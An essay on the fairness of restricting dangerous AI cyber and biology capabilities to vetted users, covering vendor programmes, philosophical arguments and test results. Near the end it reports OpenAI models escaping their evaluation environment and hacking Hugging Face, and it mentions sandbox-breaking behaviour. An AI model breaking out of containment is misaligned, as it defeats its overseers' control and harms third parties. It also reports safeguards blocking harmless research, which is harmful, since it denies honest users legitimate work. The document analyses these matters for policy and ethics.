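# Justice of Restricting Dangerous AI Capabilities to Vetted Users

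## How access to dangerous AI capabilities is restricted today

Some AI companies now give most customers a version of their most capable systems that declines certain work in cybersecurity and biology, or passes it to a weaker model. A smaller group gets the same systems with fewer limits after the company has checked who they are, what they do and why they want access, a process usually called vetting. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started a vetting programme for cybersecurity in February 2026, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started one in April. Both have since added tiers, changed names and moved models between tiers. The arrangements described below are as of December 2026, and some will probably change.

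### What makes a capability dangerous

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could help a user cause severe harm. The standard example in cybersecurity is finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that let an outsider in) and writing exploits (working code that takes advantage of them). A criminal can use this skill to break into a hospital's records, but the hospital's own technicians also need it to find flaws so they can repair them. A capability with both legitimate and harmful uses is called dual-use. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The same request could come from a developer about to patch a program or from someone looking for a way into a system.

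In biology, too, the same AI ability can be both useful and dangerous. Gene therapists deliver treatments inside small viruses called adeno-associated viruses, and they want to predict how a genetic change will affect the way the virus's outer shell assembles. Anthropic gave this task to its model Claude Mythos 5 and reported, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that models of this class beat specialised protein models at it without having been trained for it. This ability could help gene therapists, but Anthropic worries that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. That risk is a plausible inference from the experiment, which tested only the useful application.

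How much these restrictions matter depends on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools available. If an attacker could get the same help from a search engine, a restriction burdens honest users without hindering the attacker.

Developers use several layers of safeguards to reduce misuse. They train the model to refuse some requests. They also use classifiers, separate AI systems that screen traffic and can stop the main model from answering. Finally, they monitor use over time, because an attack may consist of many requests that look harmless individually. Anthropic announced in June that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to support this monitoring.

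These restrictions don't work on an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers training produces) anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot vet the users, and users can remove the safeguards. As early as February, OpenAI expected cyber-capable open-weight models to be widely available soon. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that by November some security researchers were complaining to TechCrunch that the limits on OpenAI's lower vetted tier left them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The programmes in this section all concern closed models, which run only on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control.

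### Five forms of restriction

The simplest restriction is to refuse a request from everyone. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, its coding model of February 2026, to refuse clearly malicious requests such as stealing credentials, and even vetted users may not use it to create malware or test other people's systems without permission. In one area, Anthropic went further and limited what a model can do for anyone, including vetted users. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company deliberately limited its newest model's gains in some skills that could speed up AI development itself, such as improving the architecture of language models.

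A company can also withhold a model from all outside users. Usually this happens only in the period before a release. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an unreleased model, and it used the time before release to prepare. A company can also withdraw a model after release. On 12 June Anthropic suspended its two newest models for every customer after a US export-control directive aimed at foreign nationals.

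In a staged release, a developer widens access over time, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. More recently, Google gave cyber defenders a preview of Gemini 4 Carbon in late October 2026, and everyone else waited a few weeks until the model's general release on 10 November (TecAdmin, 2026).

Under trusted access, vetted users get capabilities, or weaker safeguards, that other users do not get, and the difference has no end date. OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that advanced capabilities should reach defenders broadly, but that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Supporters hope that defenders will find and repair security flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Policy researchers call this approach differential access.

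Some access is limited to enterprise customers, with a business contract taking the place of vetting. Help Net Security reported that customers of Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organisations, can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without passing the company's cyber verification. Claude Security scans code for vulnerabilities, monitors changes to the code and tracks whether the vulnerabilities have been fixed, so customers get the model inside a tool with a fairly narrow purpose. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a similar arrangement, a partner programme in which approved firms build OpenAI's restricted models into their own security products and services.

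Real cases mix these forms. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but gave selected partners trusted access. It also said it hoped to bring the same level of capability to all users once its safeguards were good enough, which makes the episode look like the first step of a staged release. The distinction matters morally because it is easier to ask people to wait than to tell them they will never qualify.

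### One model in two versions

The clearest case of unequal access is a pair of Anthropic products, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which share the same underlying model. Anthropic (2026) called them "two configurations" in the technical report for the June launch. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards, while Mythos has some of those safeguards lifted and is available to customers Anthropic has approved.

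The classifiers screen each customer request before Fable answers it. If they detect one of the covered subjects, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead, and Anthropic notifies the customer of the switch. At the June launch, the covered subjects were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic said that the switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos in the rest.

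Users' experiences vary widely around that average. A molecular biologist may trigger the classifiers all day, while a novelist is unlikely to notice them, because Anthropic chose to divert most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, in order to release the model sooner. The company disclosed this and called its safeguards stricter than ideal.

Anthropic can lift the safeguards subject by subject. In June its cybersecurity partners received the model with the cyber safeguards off. It planned a version for biomedical researchers with the biology and chemistry safeguards off but the cyber safeguards still on. A vaccine laboratory approved for that version would therefore not also get hacking tools, which seems sensible.

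The current versions date from 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that they too share one model. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing (an authorised attack on a system to find its weak points), exploit writing and most biology research tasks. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cyber requests, and the newer Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks than with the previous Fable. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, and Anthropic said that the protection was as robust as before. If so, much of the earlier blocking was unnecessary. Anthropic's figures don't show how many of the remaining blocks affect honest users.

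The inequality between vetted and unvetted users seems to come mostly from safeguards, and much less from differences in the models' ability. Anthropic tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 vulnerabilities that others had already published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. The gap in raw ability is therefore modest, at least on this test, but the public does not get Opus with its safeguards disabled.

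OpenAI controls access to its models' cybersecurity capabilities through a programme now called Daybreak, which has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue removes the screening around the company's general models for approved defenders. Daybreak Red adds models with special cybersecurity training, which also refuse fewer requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each arrangement completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, then the general model, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95.0%.

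Blue approval made almost no difference on this test, because removing the outer screening does little when the model has already been trained to refuse. The result does not make Blue worthless, since OpenAI designed it for everyday defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware, but wrote this test itself and filled it with the hardest kind of request. For the most sensitive work, though, the main divide is between people with Red approval and everyone else, including many vetted professionals.

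### The main programmes in December 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's first programme, Project Glasswing, gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software. Anthropic chose the partners, added more from time to time, and said in June it would widen access in consultation with the US government. It has since opened two programmes that organisations can apply to join, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. It expanded both shortly before Mythos 5.2 came out.

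OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot based on identity checks, on 5 February 2026 and later merged it into Daybreak. In April, OpenAI named seventeen organisations that had signed up. Eight were banks or asset managers, including JPMorgan Chase and BlackRock, and most of the rest were established security and technology firms such as CrowdStrike and Nvidia. Smaller firms, such as the security research company Trail of Bits, received grants of credit. Membership has grown a great deal since then, and by November OpenAI spoke of "thousands" of security professionals in Daybreak, The Vanguard USA reported.

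OpenAI ties its access tiers to its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules first published in 2023 that grades how dangerous a model's capabilities are. The top grade is Critical. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model in September, reached that grade for cybersecurity, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) noted that OpenAI was not making all of its cyber capabilities equally accessible. According to OpenAI's help pages in November, Blue members get fewer refusals on two lesser models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but face the same safeguards as the public on Astra, where users need the Red tier to get fewer refusals.

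Red access alone does not cover GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November. An organisation also needs separate approval for the model and must connect from a network address that OpenAI has put on a list. OpenAI intended to extend the model to all approved Red customers within weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*, and in the meantime gave all of them the older GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the new model as a tool for finding exploitable vulnerabilities and developing fixes. OpenAI rates it Critical as well. It reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). In a separate test of remote attacks, it completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra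 with Blue access refused every one.

For biology OpenAI has separate offerings, under the names GPT-Rosalind and Rosalind Biodefense.

| Programme | What it opens | Who qualifies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (April 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 with cyber safeguards lifted | A limited group of cyber defenders and critical-software providers | Anthropic, consulting the US government on expansion |
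| Cyber Verification Program | Mythos for cybersecurity work | Organisations that apply with a beneficial use in cybersecurity | Anthropic |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos for biomedical work | Organisations that apply with a beneficial use in biomedical research | Anthropic |
| Claude Security | Mythos 5.2 inside a code-scanning product | Claude Enterprise customers, without cyber verification | Anthropic, by contract |
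| Daybreak Blue (from Trusted Access for Cyber, February 2026) | Fewer cyber refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Approved individuals and organisations doing authorised defensive work | OpenAI |
| Daybreak Red (August 2026) | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra | Approved teams doing advanced vulnerability research or authorised attack testing | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Cyber (November 2026) | OpenAI's strongest cybersecurity model | Red organisations with a further approval | OpenAI |

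In every row of the table, the company that built the model decides who gets access. OpenAI gives little explanation for its decisions. Its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or give details of the checks behind the result. Applicants under 18 cannot join, and the programme does not operate in every region. Rejected applicants may be able to try again, but the help pages describe no appeal to anyone outside the company.

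OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, says that the vetting measures will not prevent all misuse and are one layer among several.

Tighter limits on unvetted users can also block legitimate work. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, it rated both Critical and tightened their safeguards. TecAdmin reports that OpenAI itself says these safeguards block some legitimate vulnerability research and security testing. A researcher without Daybreak approval may therefore have found the newer model less useful than the old one.

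### Restriction for safety and restriction by price

Many people lack access to the best AI models because they cannot pay for them. This also raises questions of fairness, but they differ from those raised by restricting access to vetted users, so it helps to consider them separately.

The separation between vetting and price is unusually clear with Fable and Mythos, because version 5.2 of each costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text by which companies bill). Even a rich customer cannot buy the missing capabilities without passing the vetting, and customers who pass pay no premium. By contrast, when Anthropic planned in June to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks and charge for it separately, the reason was a shortage of computing capacity, not danger. Within a month, Google restricted Gemini 4 Carbon in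 both ways, first to cyber defenders and then, in its consumer app, to subscribers to the AI Ultra plan.

As a rough test, a restriction is commercial if an excluded person could gain access by paying. If they would instead have to provide evidence of who they are and what they intend, it is a safety restriction, at least in form.

Several arrangements combine different kinds of restriction. To get Daybreak access, for example, an individual must pass an identity check and have a paid ChatGPT plan and a physical security key. These cost little for a professional in a rich country but are a greater expense elsewhere. OpenAI is offering defenders a billion dollars in credits, according to the programme's main page, OpenAI's *Daybreak*, which lowers the price but doesn't help applicants who fail the vetting.

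The Claude Enterprise route is harder to classify. Anthropic could defend it on safety grounds, since a scanning tool is harder to abuse than open-ended use of the model. But to a two-person security firm without an Enterprise contract, it looks like a way for larger customers to skip the queue. The block on distillation is also hard to classify. Anthropic argues that copied models would spread its capabilities without its safeguards, which is a real safety concern, but the block also protects its business from competitors.

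Restricting access raises a hard question of fairness even when price is not a factor. Two equally skilled and honest security researchers might send the same request. One works at a bank that belongs to Daybreak Red and gets a working exploit, which she uses to prove that a repair is urgent. The other works alone in a country where Daybreak is unavailable and gets a refusal. Nobody accuses him of anything, but he bears a burden because the company cannot tell him apart from people who might do harm. What would OpenAI have to show, and to whom, for it to be fair to ask this of him?

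## The case for equal access and the grounds for exceptions

The bank employee's access to a working exploit doesn't entitle the researcher who works alone to one, but it does entitle him to a reason for being refused. Philosophers call this the presumption of equality. Stefan Gosepath (2014) formulates it in *The Principles and the Presumption of Equality* as the principle that everyone should get the same share of a good unless some relevant difference between people justifies an unequal division, on grounds that people in general could accept. He uses the familiar example of a parent cutting a cake for children who all want as much as possible. If no child has a convincing reason for a bigger slice, the parent should cut equal slices.

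The presumption permits a great deal of inequality, because it only requires whoever treats people unequally to justify doing so. Gosepath compares it to a criminal trial, where the burden of proof is on the prosecutor, not the accused. By this standard, OpenAI has to show why some security researchers should get less access than others. A company may also ask applicants to prove that they are trustworthy, as OpenAI's vetting does, but only after it has justified the rule that requires this proof. This seems to reverse the burden of proof, but driving tests work the same way. It is fair to make a learner driver prove that she can drive only because the state had a good reason to require the test in the first place.

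Gosepath adds that we have a right to treat a person in a particular way only if our reasons are acceptable to him. Taken literally, this gives everyone a veto, including an extortionist who wants a better hacking tool. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus came close to accepting this. In his theory, a rule must suit each citizen's own values, so one citizen who thinks the needy are undeserving can block a duty to help them. T. M. Scanlon's *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025) rejects this version and holds that each person must weigh his own reasons against everyone else's. The extortionist's objection to being refused the tool then fails because his victims have a stronger objection to his having it, but an honest researcher's objection is harder to dismiss.

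### Three arguments for equal treatment

Two principles from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) bear on equal access. Fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects of reaching desirable positions, whatever their background. The difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the people who have least. Rawls wrote both for the main institutions of a society, not for one company's product rules. They apply here only if advanced AI is becoming necessary for a career in security research or biology, which is plausible but not yet certain.

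The two principles conflict here. The excluded researcher has lost an opportunity, but the worst-off person is more likely to be a patient whose hospital runs old software, and she may gain from a rule that slows attackers down. Rawls gave opportunity priority, so in his theory benefits to others cannot by themselves answer the researcher's complaint. He also proposed thinking about such conflicts by imagining that people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that each person has to care about everyone's position because she could turn out to be anyone. Someone who might be the bank's analyst, the freelancer or the patient would probably accept some restriction, but she would want the freelancer to have a way to get access.

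Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) argues that philosophers had focused too much on who gets how much. Egalitarian movements fought mainly against hierarchies in which some people command, exclude or look down on others. In her view, two people are equals when each accepts a duty to justify his actions by principles the other can accept. On this account, part of the harm of refusing someone access is that a company has ranked them as less trustworthy, and other people may adopt that ranking. For example, a client choosing between two security consultants may well ask which of them has Daybreak Red access.

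Anderson also discussed in a footnote when people may exclude someone from public discussion. Everyone gets the benefit of the doubt at first, exclusion needs demonstrated grounds, and the excluded person must have a reasonable opportunity to win back a place. She had in mind stupid, cranky and dishonest speakers, who can do limited damage. Giving everyone the benefit of the doubt looks too generous for pathogen design, but excluded people can easily be given a chance to regain access. Screening also doesn't have to rank people. Airline passengers all walk through the same scanner and few of them feel insulted, though they would have better grounds for complaint if bank employees could skip it.

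Scanlon's theory, contractualism, holds that an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any principles that no one could reasonably reject. To find these principles, one compares individuals' objections one at a time. If a rule burdens me but every alternative would burden somebody else more, I cannot reasonably reject it. Small complaints do not add up across people, so a thousand mild annoyances never outweigh one person's broken leg. Scanlon now says that his formula has serious problems, but he stands by the underlying idea that we should be able to justify our conduct to others.

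People can also object to how a rule distributes a burden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lawn that survives if at least 90% of people keep off it. Even someone who would prefer that nobody walked on the grass could object to a rule that let only a privileged racial minority do so. The same may be true of exploit-writing. Perhaps the world can safely tolerate a few thousand users, but it still matters how the company picks them.

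The objection that companies own the models they built and owe nobody a product is partly right, since a shop may stop selling knives. But Anderson counts businesses that sell to the public as part of civil society, and argues that people they turn away because of their social identity become second-class citizens. Her argument rules out discrimination but does not create a right to every product. From the libertarian side, Mises Wire argues more narrowly against Scanlon that unequal access is very different from total exclusion. This somewhat supports OpenAI's position, because the refused researcher can still use its general models, though less so if those models refuse the work he does for a living.

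*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) goes further than a presumption of equal access, arguing that selectively restricting access to AI has no moral justification. The restrictions it describes are largely economic, such as tiered pricing, subscription limits, regional markets and better terms for certain institutions. Its case against rationing knowledge by price therefore does not settle whether to restrict a tool that can be used to hack a hospital.

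### Licensing as an exception

In *Licensing Parents* (1980), Hugh LaFollette argued that the state should license parents. Most people find that conclusion hard to accept, as he knew, but his account of why societies license anything is useful even without it. Societies license drivers, doctors and pharmacists because their activities could harm others, doing them safely takes competence, and a moderately reliable procedure exists for determining who is competent. An activity that meets the first two conditions is a candidate for regulation. If it also meets the third, LaFollette thinks the state ought to regulate it.

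Exploit-writing and pathogen design both meet the condition of potential harm, but in different ways. An exploit can be used against a victim's computer within minutes, though the damage is usually limited. A pathogen design can't do harm without a laboratory, skilled people and the right materials, but the damage could be enormous. The request itself hurts no one in either case. A bad driver does harm by driving, whereas exploit code does none until someone runs it against a machine they have no right to enter, which is already a crime. This raises the question of whether it would be enough to punish the crime.

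The objection that misuse should be punished afterwards, rather than prevented by restricting access, is serious for much of cybersecurity. It is weaker where attackers live in countries that will not prosecute them, and it fails for pathogens, because punishment cannot undo an epidemic. LaFollette accepts restraint in advance when the restriction is not very onerous and the activity could easily lead to serious harm. It is a stretch to say that pathogen design could "easily" lead to such harm, or that a ban on most biology questions is "not very onerous" for anyone who studies viruses.

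LaFollette's competence requirement applies less well to dangerous AI capabilities. He worried mainly about people who do harm because they lack ability, although he counted a sense of responsibility as part of competence. The most dangerous applicant to Daybreak Red is someone with excellent skills and bad intentions, who would pass any test of exploit-writing. Vetting therefore has to assess intent, which driving examiners do not attempt. Carelessness matters more in biology, where a well-meaning scientist can cause an accident.

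That makes reliability the weakest of the three conditions. A motive is easier to fake than a parallel park, and attackers have a strong incentive to practise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that developers check users' identity and trustworthiness, much as banks do, but acknowledges that people adapt to such checks. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers split their payments over several days or accounts.

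LaFollette accepted that a test could be imperfect. He cited researchers at Nashville General Hospital who used a short interview to place 20% of the people they questioned in a risk group. A year later, serious breakdowns between parent and child were four to five times as common in that group as in the low-risk group. If the other 80% made up the low-risk group, only 50% to 56% of the breakdowns occurred in the risk group. Vetting that missed almost half of the attackers would still reduce the danger, unless those it missed were the most capable ones.

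In a footnote, he lets the standard vary with the stakes. The test must be extremely accurate if an activity could do little harm and regulation would burden people heavily, but it can be much less reliable if the activity could be exceedingly harmful and the burden is minor. This supports accepting less reliable tests for restricting pathogen design than for restricting routine hacking tools. However, the burden differs between users, since a block on virology that a dermatologist barely notices may end a virologist's project.

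LaFollette's treatment of rights is ambiguous about whether people must prove their competence to have a right. He says that people have a right to drive if they are competent, and in the next sentence that they have a right to practise medicine only if they are "demonstrably competent". The lone researcher may be honest but unable to prove it. If the right doesn't depend on proof, a refusal takes away something he is entitled to, even if the company acted reasonably. If it does, he never had the right and has nothing to complain about. The first reading seems closer to the truth. A company that refuses an honest person has not necessarily done wrong, but it has burdened him for other people's sake, and it owes him some effort to keep that burden small.

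### A certain loss against an unlikely catastrophe

Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk, mostly about whether to assess a person's complaint before the outcome is known ("ex ante") or after ("ex post"). For example, Bob lives in a city where everyone benefits from cars, and a careful driver kills him in an accident. Ex post, Bob has the strongest possible complaint against a rule that permits driving. But ex ante he faced a tiny risk of death and could expect a lifetime of benefits, so he had no good reason to reject the rule. If only ex post complaints counted, a city could allow hardly any useful activity.

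In *Contractualism and social risk*, Johann Frick (2015) defends the forward-looking view with an example in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. The first of three possible vaccines would save every child but leave each with a permanent limp. The second would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. The third would fully protect 999,000 children but do nothing for the other 1,000, whom doctors can identify in advance. Although about 1,000 children would die with either the second or the third, Frick prefers the second to the first, because the gamble is in every child's interest, and rejects the third, because the 1,000 identified children get nothing from it.

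Vetting often looks like the second vaccine but works like the third. A company might say that any honest applicant has a 95% chance of approval, but the refusals probably aren't random. A freelancer without accepted documents, in a country where the programme does not operate, has no chance, and the company could have known this when it wrote the rule. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that people's complaints should be discounted only for objective risk, not for other people's ignorance of who will lose. On that view, the freelancer keeps his full complaint even if nobody at the company knows who he is.

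The forward-looking view has a problem when a catastrophe threatens one group and the burden of preventing it falls on another. To use invented numbers, suppose that opening a pathogen-design capability to everyone adds a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 1% of the world's eight billion people, or an average of 8,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that restricting the capability takes one working day a year from each of 50,000 honest biologists. Anyone who adds up the harms will restrict it without hesitation.

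Comparing people one at a time gives a different answer. Each member of the public faces an extra one-in-a-million risk of death a year, which shortens life expectancy by about 20 minutes for someone with forty years left to live. Each biologist loses a day. On Frick's approach, taken alone, the biologist seems to have the stronger complaint, so the restriction fails. This is very hard to believe when 8,000 people would be expected to die without the restriction.

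One could instead count only actual outcomes. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the forward-looking view has implications most contractualists would find very hard to accept, and recommends an ex post approach. A pandemic victim's complaint would then outweigh any complaint about a lost working day. But this seems to justify almost any restriction against almost any danger, which was also the problem in the example of Bob and the cars. The approach also fits hacking better than pandemics, because with thousands of attacks a year somebody will certainly be a victim, whereas in the invented example there is no victim in 9,999 years out of 10,000. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes a compromise that counts both the harm people actually suffer and the risks they live under.

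Scanlon's recent paper offers a more useful correction, which is to judge general principles rather than single acts, because small effects accumulate within one person's life. If developers released a hundred such capabilities, each person's loss would grow from 20 minutes to 35 hours of life expectancy a year. The biologist's loss may grow too, depending on how the company designs the vetting. If she passes one check that covers all hundred subjects, she still loses about a day, and the restriction is now easy to justify to her. If the company wrongly refuses her on every subject, she loses a hundred days a year and still has the stronger complaint.

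Even so, the size of a catastrophe ought to count for something in itself. Scanlon grants that contractualism does not cover the whole of morality, so a contractualist can accept this without giving up the theory. The expected deaths can justify a restriction, but the company must still take care over whom it restricts, because it can often spare honest people without adding much risk for anyone else.

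Frances Kamm's ambulance cases show the limits of advance agreement to a rule. Many people think that a city may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. Far fewer think that it may forbid a driver to brake for a pedestrian he can see, even if five patients would die because he braked. Refusing an application does far less harm than killing a pedestrian, but the structure is similar. A rule that works well on average may be fair when the company adopts it, but the average no longer justifies refusing a particular applicant once a reviewer has clear evidence that the applicant is honest.

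### Access and benefit

A person who cannot use a tool may still benefit from what others do with it. If a team uses GPT-6 Cyber to find a flaw in the Linux kernel and then repairs it, everyone who installs the repair is safer, including a researcher whose application for access failed. This is probably the best argument for restricted access, since it means that unequal access can leave even the excluded better off.

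But people without access gain only if the benefits of approved users' work reach them. Approved firms will tend to examine the software that they and their clients use, so a hospital with a locally written records system may wait a long time for anyone to check it. A hospital that is slow to install updates may even be worse off for a while, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. In biology, the benefit may arrive years later as a drug that the excluded person cannot afford.

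Some benefits also come only with access. A researcher learns by using the tools, builds a reputation with what he finds, and can check a vendor's claims. Free security updates don't replace these benefits, which are what Rawls's principle of opportunity and Anderson's concern with rank are about. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving cyber defenders an advantage, suggests some compromises. Developers could let vetted researchers work under supervision in a secure environment, or release tools with reduced capabilities more widely. Supervised access could give a freelancer most of what he needs, and the reduced tools could give him at least some of it.

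### Two researchers who differ only in affiliation

To see how much affiliation alone should matter, we can assume that the two researchers are in the same city, have the same training and have reported the same number of flaws. Mara works for the bank, and Tomas freelances.

Mara's affiliation with the bank gives OpenAI some assurance, because the bank has checked her background, can log what she does, and can dismiss her if she abuses the tool. Tomas could accept all of these as reasons, since he would want similar assurances about a stranger who might attack his own machines. But they are reasons to require a background check, logs and someone who answers for the user, and an employer is only one way to provide them. Suppose two established researchers vouch for Tomas, and he agrees to work on a monitored machine under OpenAI's control. If the company still refuses him only because he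 has no employer, it has no reason he could accept for denying him access that others have.

If Mara resigned from the bank, she would lose her access despite being as honest as before. OpenAI could defend this if it had been relying on the bank to supervise her, but not if it had been treating her job as proof of good character. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would reserve the most powerful systems for "vetted organizations and purposes". Unless a one-person business counts as an organisation, that wording excludes Tomas before anyone has assessed him.

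OpenAI might answer that one agreement with a bank covers two hundred analysts, while Tomas takes up a reviewer's time for a single user. This is a fair point about reviewers' time, and it could justify making him wait, but hardly refusing him permanently. If OpenAI can supervise only fifty independent researchers, it could draw lots, but only among applicants who have passed its checks. Gosepath thinks a fair lottery may be the best procedure when a good can't be divided among everyone.

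Scanlon's 2018 book *Why Does Inequality Matter?* divides objections to unequal positions into three levels. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates them with a firm where some jobs have high pay and status. A critic can ask whether there is a good reason to have unequal positions at all, whether the firm selected people fairly, and whether everyone had a real opportunity to qualify. Tomas's objection probably fails at the first level, because some exploit-writing tools are too dangerous to give to everyone, but he has a good case at the other two.

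### The conditions for a just exception

A restriction on access can be just if it meets the following conditions. Courts applying the proportionality test examine several of them in a set order.

1. The capability could help someone cause severe harm, and keeping it from unvetted people makes that harm less likely, given the other tools they can get.
2. No milder measure would protect people about as well. LaFollette himself would have settled for tax incentives and closer supervision of unlicensed parents if these had protected children adequately. The restriction should also leave as much room for research as safety allows, and it should end when an equally capable model is available to everyone.
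3. The vetting is reliable enough for the harm at stake. This means looking at the honest people it turns away as well as the attackers it stops.
4. Anyone who offers equally good evidence of competence and intent gets the same answer, with or without an employer. The company collects no more private information than it needs. If it refuses people for something they cannot easily change, such as their nationality, it needs a much stronger justification.
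5. The people without access share in the benefits, and the restriction does not mainly protect the company or its largest customers from competition.
6. Whoever decides has the authority to do so, gives reasons, and lets a refused applicant correct mistakes, apply again and appeal to someone else. Rawls thought that mutual respect required people to offer their reasons in good faith to those concerned. OpenAI's refusals, which come with little explanation, fall short of this.

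## What the evidence says restricted access prevents

OpenAI can fairly ask Tomas to accept a refusal only if refusing unvetted people prevents some harm. That depends on four claims, which are easy to run together:

1. The model can do something dangerous.
2. It gives real people uplift.
3. Restricting it stops misuse that would otherwise happen.
4. Vetted defenders use their head start to reduce harm.

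The evidence on capability is strong, at least for cybersecurity. The evidence on prevented misuse is the weakest, which is a problem because much of the moral case for restriction depends on it. If restriction stops no misuse, the argument about defence is weaker too, because defenders get a head start only if restriction delays attackers.

### What the models can do

The best public evidence on hacking ability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that needs the companies' cooperation to test restricted models but has no product to sell. In April 2026, AISI researchers told Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). The attack takes 32 steps, from first looking around to controlling the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about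 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The network was an easy target because nobody was defending it and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once given access, but that the test couldn't show how it would do against a well-defended one.

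A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for GPT-5.5 and for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also finished a second simulation that no model had completed before. Each model had only ten attempts, so the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck. The December results are much harder to attribute to luck. AISI had spent five months building a tougher network, Zero Energy, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its designers deliberately left no route in, but Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that two OpenAI models broke it in every run they finished.

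| Simulated network | Model | Completed attacks | Who reported the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 | OpenAI |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | AISI, through Mathur |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | AISI, through Mathur |
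| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | AISI, through Mathur |

A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration mistake let the models start further inside than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably breach any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

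Irregular, an outside security company, reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security evaluation escaped their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This unplanned attack on a real target is better evidence of real-world capability than any simulation. Vetting customers could not have prevented the harm, since no customer was involved.

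### Whether people can do more with them

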